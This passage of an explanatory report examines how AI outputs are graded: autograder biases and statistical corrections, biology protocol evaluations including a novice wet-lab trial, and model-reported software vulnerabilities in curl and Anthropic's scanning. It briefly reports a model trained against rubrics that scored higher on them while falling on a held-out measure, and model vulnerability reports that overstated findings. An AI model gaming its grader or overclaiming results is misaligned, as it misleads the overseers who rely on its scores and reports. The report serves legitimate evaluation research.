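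This is a problem for methods that rely on such agreement. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) drops criteria on which several autograders often disagree. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743, as measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. But the dropped criteria may be the ones that need the most expertise. In the assay rubric, they might well include a criterion about whether the new buffer suits the enzyme.

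Corsi and colleagues instructed the models to resist bunching marks in the middle, but that didn't make any of the three more accurate either. Information about the usual distribution of marks helped two of them.

Adjusting the marks arithmetically afterwards helped somewhat more. Claude marked too low on average, and adding 3.9 points to each mark cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 depending on the university, raised the error to 7.6, slightly above the uncorrected 7.4. Stretching moves a strong essay's mark closer to the right level, but it also enlarges accidental differences between equally good essays.

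Language models also use too narrow a range of marks when they grade younger students. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models marked 1,000 school essays on a scale from 1 to 6. The models gave 97% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human markers, and essays that human markers gave a 6 got an average of 4.0 from the models. The best commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with the human marks about as closely as human markers agree with one another, but it marked only 50 essays and the margin of error was wide. Stronger models may well have less of this problem.

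Autograders are not consistently harsher or more generous than humans overall, so an assessor can't apply a correction from someone else's study. Twelve of the 18 open-weight models marked lower than humans on average, and the rest marked higher. Smith, Shore and Francis had ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays, and Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that its marks were typically higher than the human ones.

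### Does length impress an autograder?

Researchers often warn that autograders overrate long answers, and some results support this. When Meta's researchers set no length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to get higher scores. Rao and Callison-Burch asked an autograder to classify the length of replies in 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

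The essay studies found something different. Corsi and colleagues combined length and density of information into one measure, and it predicted the human marks about as strongly as the machine ones. Length may have been a sign of better work, or the human markers may have had the same bias. The models also rewarded complex sentences, which had no detectable effect on the human marks. On the school essays, the models gave length less weight than humans did. The correlation between length and mark was 0.73 for humans and 0.42 for the typical model. That model marked the shortest fifth of essays about half a point too high and the longest fifth 0.8 points too low.

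The type of grading probably explains some of the difference. Checklist grading gives an answer credit for each extra item it covers, while the school essays each got one overall mark. None of these studies isolates the effect of length. To measure it, assessors could pad some answers with text that adds nothing, mark them again and see whether the scores rise.

The school essays also show how a correction can go wrong. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert scores to the human scale. They measured agreement using a kappa statistic that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The average score of the three best open-weight models reached 0.621. A formula based only on word count reached 0.688, and the two combined reached 0.758, about the same as the agreement between two human markers.

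A correction can make an autograder agree better with experts but also make its scores less valid. The formula now awards marks for length, much like the word-counting marker that Christodoulou and Wheadon imagined. A school that wants to reproduce its teachers' marks might be satisfied with the closer agreement, but students who learned of the formula could simply write more. The formula would be even less suitable for marking AI systems, since a developer can double the length of a model's answers with one instruction.

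### Correcting a pass rate

If the result of an assessment is the share of answers that succeed, the correction needs only two facts about the autograder. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. In these terms, the earlier formula for how grading errors distort a pass rate becomes

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

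Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

*observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)*

and therefore

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

If an autograder's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks gets an observed rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, and about two-thirds of its passes are mistakes. The correction formula recovers the true rate, since (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 is 0.05. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, no correction is possible, because the autograder passes good and bad answers at the same rate and the formula divides by zero.

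When successes are rare, the answer depends strongly on the specificity. These are the corrected rates for an observed rate of 14% and a sensitivity of 90%:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 86% | 0% |
| 88% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 92% | 7.3% |
| 94% | 9.5% |

Suppose experts judged 100 answers to be bad and the autograder failed 90 of them. Its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, so the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 12%. Reporting only "5% after correction" would hide most of that uncertainty. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected rate only from 5% to 5.7%.

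Chen and colleagues suggest using the same two rates, sensitivity and specificity, to give reliable autograders more weight when several vote on whether a criterion is clear enough to keep. A yes vote multiplies the odds that the criterion is clear by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). That is 9 for an autograder with both rates at 90%, but only 2.25 if its specificity is 60%. Chen and colleagues have not tested this weighting. It also assumes that autograders make mistakes independently, so three models that tend to make the same mistakes would appear to provide much stronger evidence than they do.

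### Adding a few expert marks

Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic marks with a few expert ones and doesn't require anyone to estimate sensitivity or specificity. Experts mark a random sample of the answers. The autograder marks the same sample and all the remaining answers. The estimate is

*true rate ≈ autograder's pass rate on the remaining answers + (experts' pass rate − autograder's pass rate) on the sample*

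For example, the autograder passes 14% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of another 200, it passes 28 (14%) and the experts pass 10 (5%), a difference of −9 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 14% − 9%, or 5%. Because the sample is random, the difference shows how far off the autograder is on this set of answers. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the autograder is bad, but a bad autograder makes it less precise.

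A refined version gives the automatic marks less weight the less closely they follow the expert marks. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for this example and for a model that succeeds half the time, again with sensitivity and specificity at 90%.

| Method | True rate of 50% | True rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expert marks alone | ±6.9 | ±3.0 |
| With 2,000 automatic marks added | ±4.9 | ±4.5 |
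| With the automatic marks weighted | ±4.5 | ±2.7 |

At a true rate of 50%, even the simple version is as precise as 400 expert marks would be. At 5%, the autograder's false passes outnumber the real successes by almost two to one, and the simple version is less precise than using the expert marks alone. The weighted version is not less precise than the expert marks alone, but it still raises the precision of the 200 marks only to that of about 260. If the autograder's specificity were 99%, it would raise it to that of nearly 600.

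This is awkward for assessments of dangerous capabilities, where early successes are likely to be rare. An autograder that looks good at 90% would then save the experts hardly any work. Assessors would do better with one that almost never passes a bad answer, even if it fails some good ones.

### When the corrections fail

Both corrections can fail when the expert marks come from an older model's answers. A stronger model may make fewer obvious mistakes, which would make its wrong answers harder to detect. If the autograder's specificity falls from 90% to 80% on the new answers while the true success rate stays at 5%, the observed rate rises to 23.5%. The error-rate formula with the old figures gives 17%, and subtracting the old difference of 9 points gives 14.5%. Either way, the assessors would report a success rate about three times the true one.

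Expert marks on an older model's answers can lead to a wrong correction for a new model, even if the autograder hasn't become any worse. Suppose the autograder passes 90% of correct answers and fails 90% of incorrect ones. A new model that succeeds half the time then has an observed rate of 50%, because the false passes and false failures balance. The error-rate formula correctly gives 50%, but subtracting the 9-point overestimate measured on the older model gives 41%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a fresh random sample of expert-marked answers for every model.

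The risk is greater if the developer trained the model against the autograder or its rubric. Meta's researchers saw this after their first round of training. On a scale where human writing scores 10, their small model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on a second set meant to measure the same quality fell from 10.4 before the training to 7.0. An autograder that experts had checked on the untrained model's text would have given a badly misleading result for the trained one.

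New expert grades are expensive, but some researchers collect them. For the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists read three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which model wrote each. The paper compares their judgements with those of an autograder whose rubrics were written before the scientists read the follow-ups.

The sample also has to include answers that the autograder failed. The UK's AI Security Institute had experts check only plans that its autograder had called feasible. Such a check can reveal false passes but not false failures, so it gives a minimum for the true success rate, not an estimate. In the example with a 14% pass rate, experts who read all the passes would confirm 4.5% of all answers as good but miss the 0.5% that were good and that the autograder had failed.

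Both methods estimate the marks experts would have given, so neither can correct for a faulty rubric, such as the one that accepts the phosphate buffer.

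## Would a laboratory protocol written by a model work?

An expert who passes a protocol on paper is predicting that it would work in a laboratory, and someone has to run it to test that prediction. For example, a biologist who passes the alkaline phosphatase plan is predicting that the wells will turn yellow, but they won't, because the new buffer contains phosphate.

### From a plausible plan to a working one

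The evidence that a protocol works forms a rough ladder, and each rung costs more to reach than the one before.

| Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|
| An expert reads the protocol and finds it plausible | Whether it leaves out something essential |
| A grader finds every element the rubric requires | Whether those elements are enough for the work to succeed |
| A skilled person carries it out and it works | Whether it would work without that person's skill |
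| A novice carries it out and it works | Whether it would work for other novices, or in a worse-equipped laboratory |

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Suppose a plan has the student switch to a buffer without EDTA or phosphate but doesn't give the buffer's pH. Alkaline phosphatase works best in alkaline conditions, so in a neutral buffer the wells might hardly change colour. A grader following a rubric would catch the omission only if the rubric's writer had thought of pH.

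Models often seem to leave out information. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) compared 100 DNA-sequencing protocols reconstructed by ten AI systems with reference versions. Of these reconstructions, 88 left out information that the system could have recovered, while only 24 had a wrong operation or target. These figures count differences from a reference, so some of the omissions may be harmless in practice.

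A skilled person given the plan with no pH would probably make the buffer alkaline out of habit, and the model would get credit for the person's knowledge. A novice is more likely to follow the plan literally, but may lack hands-on skills such as measuring tiny volumes or keeping cells free of contamination. Researchers call these skills tacit knowledge because people learn them mostly by practice and find them hard to write down. If the novice fails, the result alone doesn't show whether the plan or the technique was at fault.

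Some tests are easier to grade because they contain a planted fault. For the protocol questions in *LABBench2* (2026), experts introduced an error into a protocol that would cause an "unambiguous negative result". The grader then knows what the model should find, as in the assay example. However, finding one serious fault in someone else's protocol is a different skill from writing a protocol that has none.

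*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests the second skill with tasks in molecular cloning, a routine technique for joining pieces of DNA. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 27% of the protocol-writing tasks. Most failures were near misses, spoiled by the kind of "blocking" error that experienced molecular biologists normally check for. They were rarely due to missing basic knowledge.

With ten attempts per task, the model solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. If it had a 27% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 48, so some tasks must be much harder for it than others. Solving a task at least once in ten attempts matters only to someone who can identify a good plan among the ten.

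### How developers grade biology answers

Developers publish most of their biology results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used both expert ratings and automatic scores. Experts worked through dangerous scenarios with the model, then rated the results on two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The feasibility scale runs from 0 (fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a plan that a "motivated expert could execute without significant modifications").

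The top feasibility mark therefore assumes that an expert will carry out the plan. This suits Anthropic's question of whether the model could replace scarce specialists. It is less suited to Anthropic's other question, whether the model could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, because a plan could deserve a 3 and still be too difficult for them.

The experts also rated scenarios they had developed themselves, so their ratings partly reflect how well they questioned the model. The biologists gave the model a median uplift rating of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the choice of experts could easily change the result.

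The automatic tests have fixed thresholds above which a score counts as notable. Anthropic bases one of the two thresholds described below on expert performance, as OpenAI does for its open-ended protocol questions.

| Test | Notable level | Basis for the level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | A fixed score | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 | Average score of experts | 0.58 |

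Anthropic developed the long virology tasks with two companies and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. One of Claude Mythos 5.1's scores is only just above the threshold. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that earlier model's scores as 0.81 and 0.94. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Mythos Preview on the second task, even though Anthropic considers it generally more capable than its predecessors. This suggests that small differences in scores on these tasks mean little.

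The April card also reported a trial in which graders counted critical failures in virology protocols. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. This count can show progress before anyone succeeds, but it is a poor measure of how near success is. If failures were spread randomly across protocols, an average of 4.3 would leave about one protocol in 70 with none. The average would have to drop to 0.7 for half of the protocols to have none.

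Anthropic acknowledges that another automatic test, on DNA design, may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work. It plans to drop the test from future cards.

OpenAI's protocol questions adapt a test by the research organization FutureHouse, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The overview also lists an unpublished test of tacit knowledge by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Readers have not always had enough detail to judge such results. For example, OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 reporting criteria for the protocol test, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

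OpenAI also brings in outside testers. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio controlled the methods, which combined benchmarks with open-ended conversations. Refusals can complicate such tests. In another assessment, a model matched the leading ones on a protein-design test only after SecureBio corrected for how often each model refused.

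Google's published rules deal more with what should happen after a result than with how to grade an answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one of four risk areas. A later version of the framework, described in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds lower "tracked" levels so that assessment begins before a model reaches a critical level.

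Even a clear scale is hard to use if nobody has said which score matters. In its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported an exercise in which no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold but asked what score would have shown that it had. The complaint is fair, because without such a figure readers can't tell whether 3 is far from the threshold or close to it.

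### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, has 279 questions about practical laboratory work in virology. Developers often report it alongside open-ended tests, although it is not open-ended itself. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

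Experts average 22.1% on the test, and 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images. These scores are low largely because of the all-or-nothing rule. On a question with six statements, someone with an independent 78% chance of judging each statement correctly gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time. To score 58%, as Mythos 5.1 did, a model would need to judge about 91% of statements correctly. Its score would then be 2.6 times the experts' with less than 1.2 times their accuracy on each statement.

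The rule makes some sense for laboratory work, where one false belief can ruin an experiment. But a model that outscores the experts under this rule has not shown that it can do their laboratory work. Virologists who score 22% still run successful experiments, since they can look things up, ask colleagues and try again.

Small technical changes can also affect the ranking. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful.

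### The UK institute's laboratory checks

In late 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute first saw models write protocols that reviewers judged accurate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that these protocols have since proved feasible in a wet lab, meaning a real laboratory rather than a computer simulation. The report is the institute's first public overview and covers two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

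This is better evidence than another expert's opinion, because it shows that protocols accepted on paper can work, though not how often they do. To find that out, assessors would need to know what share of the accepted protocols fail in the laboratory and what share of the rejected ones would have worked.

The institute also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a demanding virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The report says that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

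On troubleshooting, it found models up to 90% better than human experts. The 90% figure is the best result, and it is relative, so if experts scored 40%, a model that was 90% better would score 76%.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of the fourth rung. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

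All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then received goals but no protocols or technical guidance. They had to find out what to do and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Five low-risk tasks stood in for parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. The grading was an execution check in which staff measured the samples with instruments and compared the results with numerical criteria, without knowing which group each sample came from.

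People still had to choose those criteria. After the study, but before they knew which group each participant was in, the researchers lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. The original threshold was unrealistic given the quantities supplied, so they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task:

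| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring small volumes) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row was the main outcome, and only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

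The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the result makes a very large effect unlikely but is weak evidence that there was no effect.

Partial progress was more informative than task completion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after finding few completions, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

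Cell culture showed the largest benefit, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session, though the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge. AI made no visible difference to success at cloning, even though much of cloning is planning that people can do on a computer.

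### What went wrong in the cloning task

A reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND offers a partial explanation for the cloning result. To succeed, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, choose a method for joining them, and carry it out. Under the original coding, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed. That made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

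Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces, only some of which were the right ones. They checked the participants' notebooks and coded what each person had used in the final attempt.

| Outcome for the AI group | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
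| Chose wrong materials or a wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Appeared to have a workable plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The original criterion had the same weakness as a rubric that rewards longer answers. It did not penalize wrong choices, so a participant could meet it by requesting nearly everything. Under the stricter coding, the success rate among people with a workable plan rises from 21% to 41%.

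Rodriguez and colleagues point out that 41% is an upper estimate, since some people with the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more capable overall. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so hands-on skill was also an obstacle.

The 2025 models often gave participants bad advice, including several serious mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make. They also coped badly with poorly worded questions, so it is quite possible that the same trial would show a larger benefit today. But to estimate how much of the missing benefit was due to bad advice, one would also need to know how often the internet group, which did slightly better at cloning, got bad advice.

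### Why written tests had suggested more

Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Results from written tests were more dramatic. Scale AI reported that novices who used language models beat trained experts on several biology benchmarks. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of that study, gives the study's headline result as a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, from about 5% to about 17% (the rounded rates give 3.4).

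| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices on written biology tests | About 5% | About 17% | 4.16 |
| Non-experts writing a feasible protocol, UK institute | Not given | Not given | Almost 5 |
| Novice trial, core tasks, as forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Novice trial, core tasks, observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Novice trial, typical task, pooled estimate | Not given | Not given | 1.42 |

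These studies used different people, tasks and models, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Still, a fourfold ratio is well outside the trial's range for a typical task. Anyone who used the written results to predict laboratory success would have expected far too much from the 2025 models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have struggled to get good answers from the models. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some things are easier to learn by watching.

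But this can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in Scale AI's study were also novices, and the models helped them a great deal on written tasks. The laboratory work took eight weeks, while the written tasks took a few hours, so mistakes in a plan had time to cause problems.

### Do paper grades overstate or understate the danger?

One side of the dispute holds that grades given to written protocols overstate the danger because laboratory work is hard. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI makes a significant difference if the difficulty lies in finding information, but can contribute less for now if it lies in physical work that takes feel and years of practice. The trial gives this view some support. Real projects would be harder than the trial, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them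 separately.

However, the cell culture results suggest that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier in some tasks than people assumed. Most of the AI group's cloning failures happened before the hands-on work or resulted from a bad choice of materials or method, and better models could help with both kinds of failure.

The opposing argument is that grading plans on paper understates the danger because experts reject plans that a user could repair. A test usually gives a model one chance to write a plan, and a single blocking error can make the plan fail. A real user could show the model the failed result and try again, as participants in the trial were free to do. If a second check repaired half of the failed plans in *BenchBench-Cloning*, the best model's pass rate would rise from 27% to about 64%.

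An experienced biologist would catch the errors in that benchmark, but a novice might not. Anthropic saw the same problem with Mythos 5.1, which began with optimistic plans and revised them readily when challenged. People who knew how to challenge it caught the errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward. The argument that users could repair the plans is therefore strong for trained users but weak for novices, unless models learn to check their own plans reliably. *BenchBench-Cloning* leaves that question to future work.

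Both sides can be right about the same set of grades. In this invented example, experts read 100 plans for a harmless procedure and accept 40 of them:

| Experts' verdict | Plans that a skilled person could make work | Plans that a novice could make work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (40 plans) | 28 | 8 |
| Rejected (60 plans) | 18 | 2 |
| All 100 plans | 46 | 10 |

The pass rate of 40% is slightly lower than the success rate a skilled user could achieve with the model, and four times what a novice could achieve. To detect these errors, assessors would have to ask both skilled users and novices to carry out a random sample of the plans, including rejected ones, and count how many worked. Regrading the plans on paper would not reveal either error.

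## Is a vulnerability reported by a model real, and would the exploit work?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the input or code that uses it. A computer can often test an exploit in minutes, while testing a laboratory protocol can take weeks. Grading can still be hard because "real" has several meanings, so people who agree on what a program does can disagree about whether it has a real vulnerability.

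### Five questions about one report

Suppose a model examines an image viewer and reports that a damaged file makes the viewer crash. An assessor could ask at least five questions about the report.

| Question | For the image viewer |
|---|---|
| Is there a bug? | Does the damaged file crash the program? |
| Can an attacker reach it? | Can a stranger get the program to open such a file? |
| Does it cross a security boundary? | Does the attacker gain a power they didn't already have, such as reading the user's other files? |
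| Does an exploit work against normal defences? | Does the attack still succeed on an ordinary computer with its usual protections on? |
| Does it matter to users? | Does anyone use the program in the way the attack requires? |

If the viewer only opens icons that come with it, the bug exists, but an outside attacker can't reach it. The questions don't form a strict sequence, though. A flaw that reveals passwords can matter a lot even if no attacker could use it to run their own code.

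When the internet company Cloudflare searches its own software with AI models, it checks separately whether code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach the bug. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that models reason better about these questions when each is a separate task. One group of agents looks for bugs, and another agent tries to disprove each finding but can't add findings of its own. For code that several programs share, further agents then check whether input from outside can reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage.

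In a recent dispute over a bug in curl, nobody doubted that the bug was real. Curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with about thirty billion installations. Under a series of unlikely conditions, it could accept a security certificate that it should have rejected. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and agreed with them in June 2026, more than four months after the appeal reached them.

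Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, argues in his blog post *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the project shouldn't issue a CVE for an almost purely theoretical risk, because each new CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their software. His verdict on a report therefore includes a judgement about whether a warning would do more good than harm. That is sensible for a maintainer, but it has little to do with how well the reporter, or a model, can find faults.

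curl's written policy works much like a rubric. The project grades vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, mainly by how hard they are to exploit and how much damage they could do. The policy also lists problems that usually don't count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, faults that appear only when a programmer uses curl in an undocumented way, and crashes that lead to nothing worse. Another project with a different list could reach a different verdict on the same bug.

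### Two reviews of curl

According to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the curl team received a report from Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in its code. After several hours of work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. It classed the other three as false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

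The second review began in November, after curl joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. The first message reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium severity and the rest low. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers accepted five, all at low severity. They found that 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, because the change it proposed would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

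| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Share that were real bugs | 40% | 91% |
| Share that were vulnerabilities | 20% | 11% |

In the November batch, 91% of the findings were real bugs and 11% were vulnerabilities. The findings improved a great deal after May by the first measure but got worse by the second. Neither comparison is very reliable, because one more accepted finding in May would have doubled that month's share of vulnerabilities.

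The two reports also labeled their findings differently. Besides the five claimed vulnerabilities, the May report described about twenty problems as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them. If all twenty were real, 22 of the 25 findings were real bugs, or 88%, which is close to the November figure. But the May report called only a fifth of its findings vulnerabilities, while the November report used that label for 45 of 68, or two-thirds. The maintainers had not yet reviewed the other 23. The main change may therefore have been how readily the tool labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the November reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

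Meanwhile, curl had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Reports had been arriving faster than the maintainers could comfortably handle, many of them about combinations of options that nobody was likely to use. The project decided to treat more of these as ordinary bugs, but it could not dismiss every low-severity report, because reporters can appeal. If a quarter of the 36 ordinary bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard, the November share would have been 31% instead of 11%. Nobody knows the real number, and to find it the maintainers would have to grade a sample of the November reports by the old standard, or some older reports by the new one.

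Reporters and maintainers also have an interest in the verdict. A reporter gets more credit for a vulnerability than for a bug, and a maintainer who accepts a vulnerability has to write an advisory and prepare a public announcement. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public. daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that each report is first labeled "ASSESS" and later "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM". Anyone can comment, and the maintainers will reconsider if someone makes a convincing case. This at least lets outsiders check whether overworked graders have become too strict.

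A low acceptance rate doesn't rule out a serious finding. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanning service to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and rated its severity high. They didn't rate it critical because a real-world attack would need many specific conditions at once, and a failed attempt would probably just crash the program. The acceptance rate is useful for judging how much of a maintainer's time a tool wastes, but the worst flaw found may matter more than the average quality of the reports when assessing danger.

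The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed. Other AI tools had led to two or three hundred fixes in curl in the months before the May review, so few easy flaws may have been left. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes curl as perhaps one of the hardest tests of vulnerability discovery that Mythos Preview faced. The same model might find far more vulnerabilities in a project that nobody had examined.

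### What Anthropic's 94% measures

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
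| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six firms try to reproduce each finding, decide whether it is a real bug and assess its severity. They judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings valid, or 94.2%, a share that Anthropic calls the true positive rate.

The 94.2% includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code isn't normally reachable or because the project doesn't try to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic counts both because it relies on the firms' verdicts and often learns the maintainers' view only later. By this definition, curl's November batch would probably score close to 91%, not 11%.

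Anthropic warns that the rate is only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to rise. So far, maintainers have patched 12% of the 5,087 findings reported to them. Many maintainers have not yet got to the rest, so an unpatched finding isn't necessarily false. Patch counts can also include bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. The curl project fixes every bug it knows of, so all 41 real bugs from November could eventually count as patched, though the maintainers consider only five of them vulnerabilities.

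The firms have also not reviewed a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical as of May. That group accounted for 1,752 of the roughly 1,900 findings reviewed by then, or about nine in ten. Reviewers had checked more than a quarter of the candidates rated high or critical, compared with only about 1% of the rest.

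Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the security company Echo warned the rate may describe only the best candidates. This is possible because the evidence may be stronger for flaws the model rates as severe. The bias could also go the other way if the model's most alarming claims are overstated. The curl batch cannot be used to measure this bias because it differs from Anthropic's reviewed sample in two ways at once. Nearly all of its findings had a low rating, and the maintainers applied a stricter test than the firms do.

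With 31,590 candidates still unreviewed, the valid share of all candidates could in principle be anywhere from 16% to 99%. If the firms reviewed a random sample of 200 of the remaining candidates, they could estimate the valid share of all the remaining ones to within about seven percentage points.

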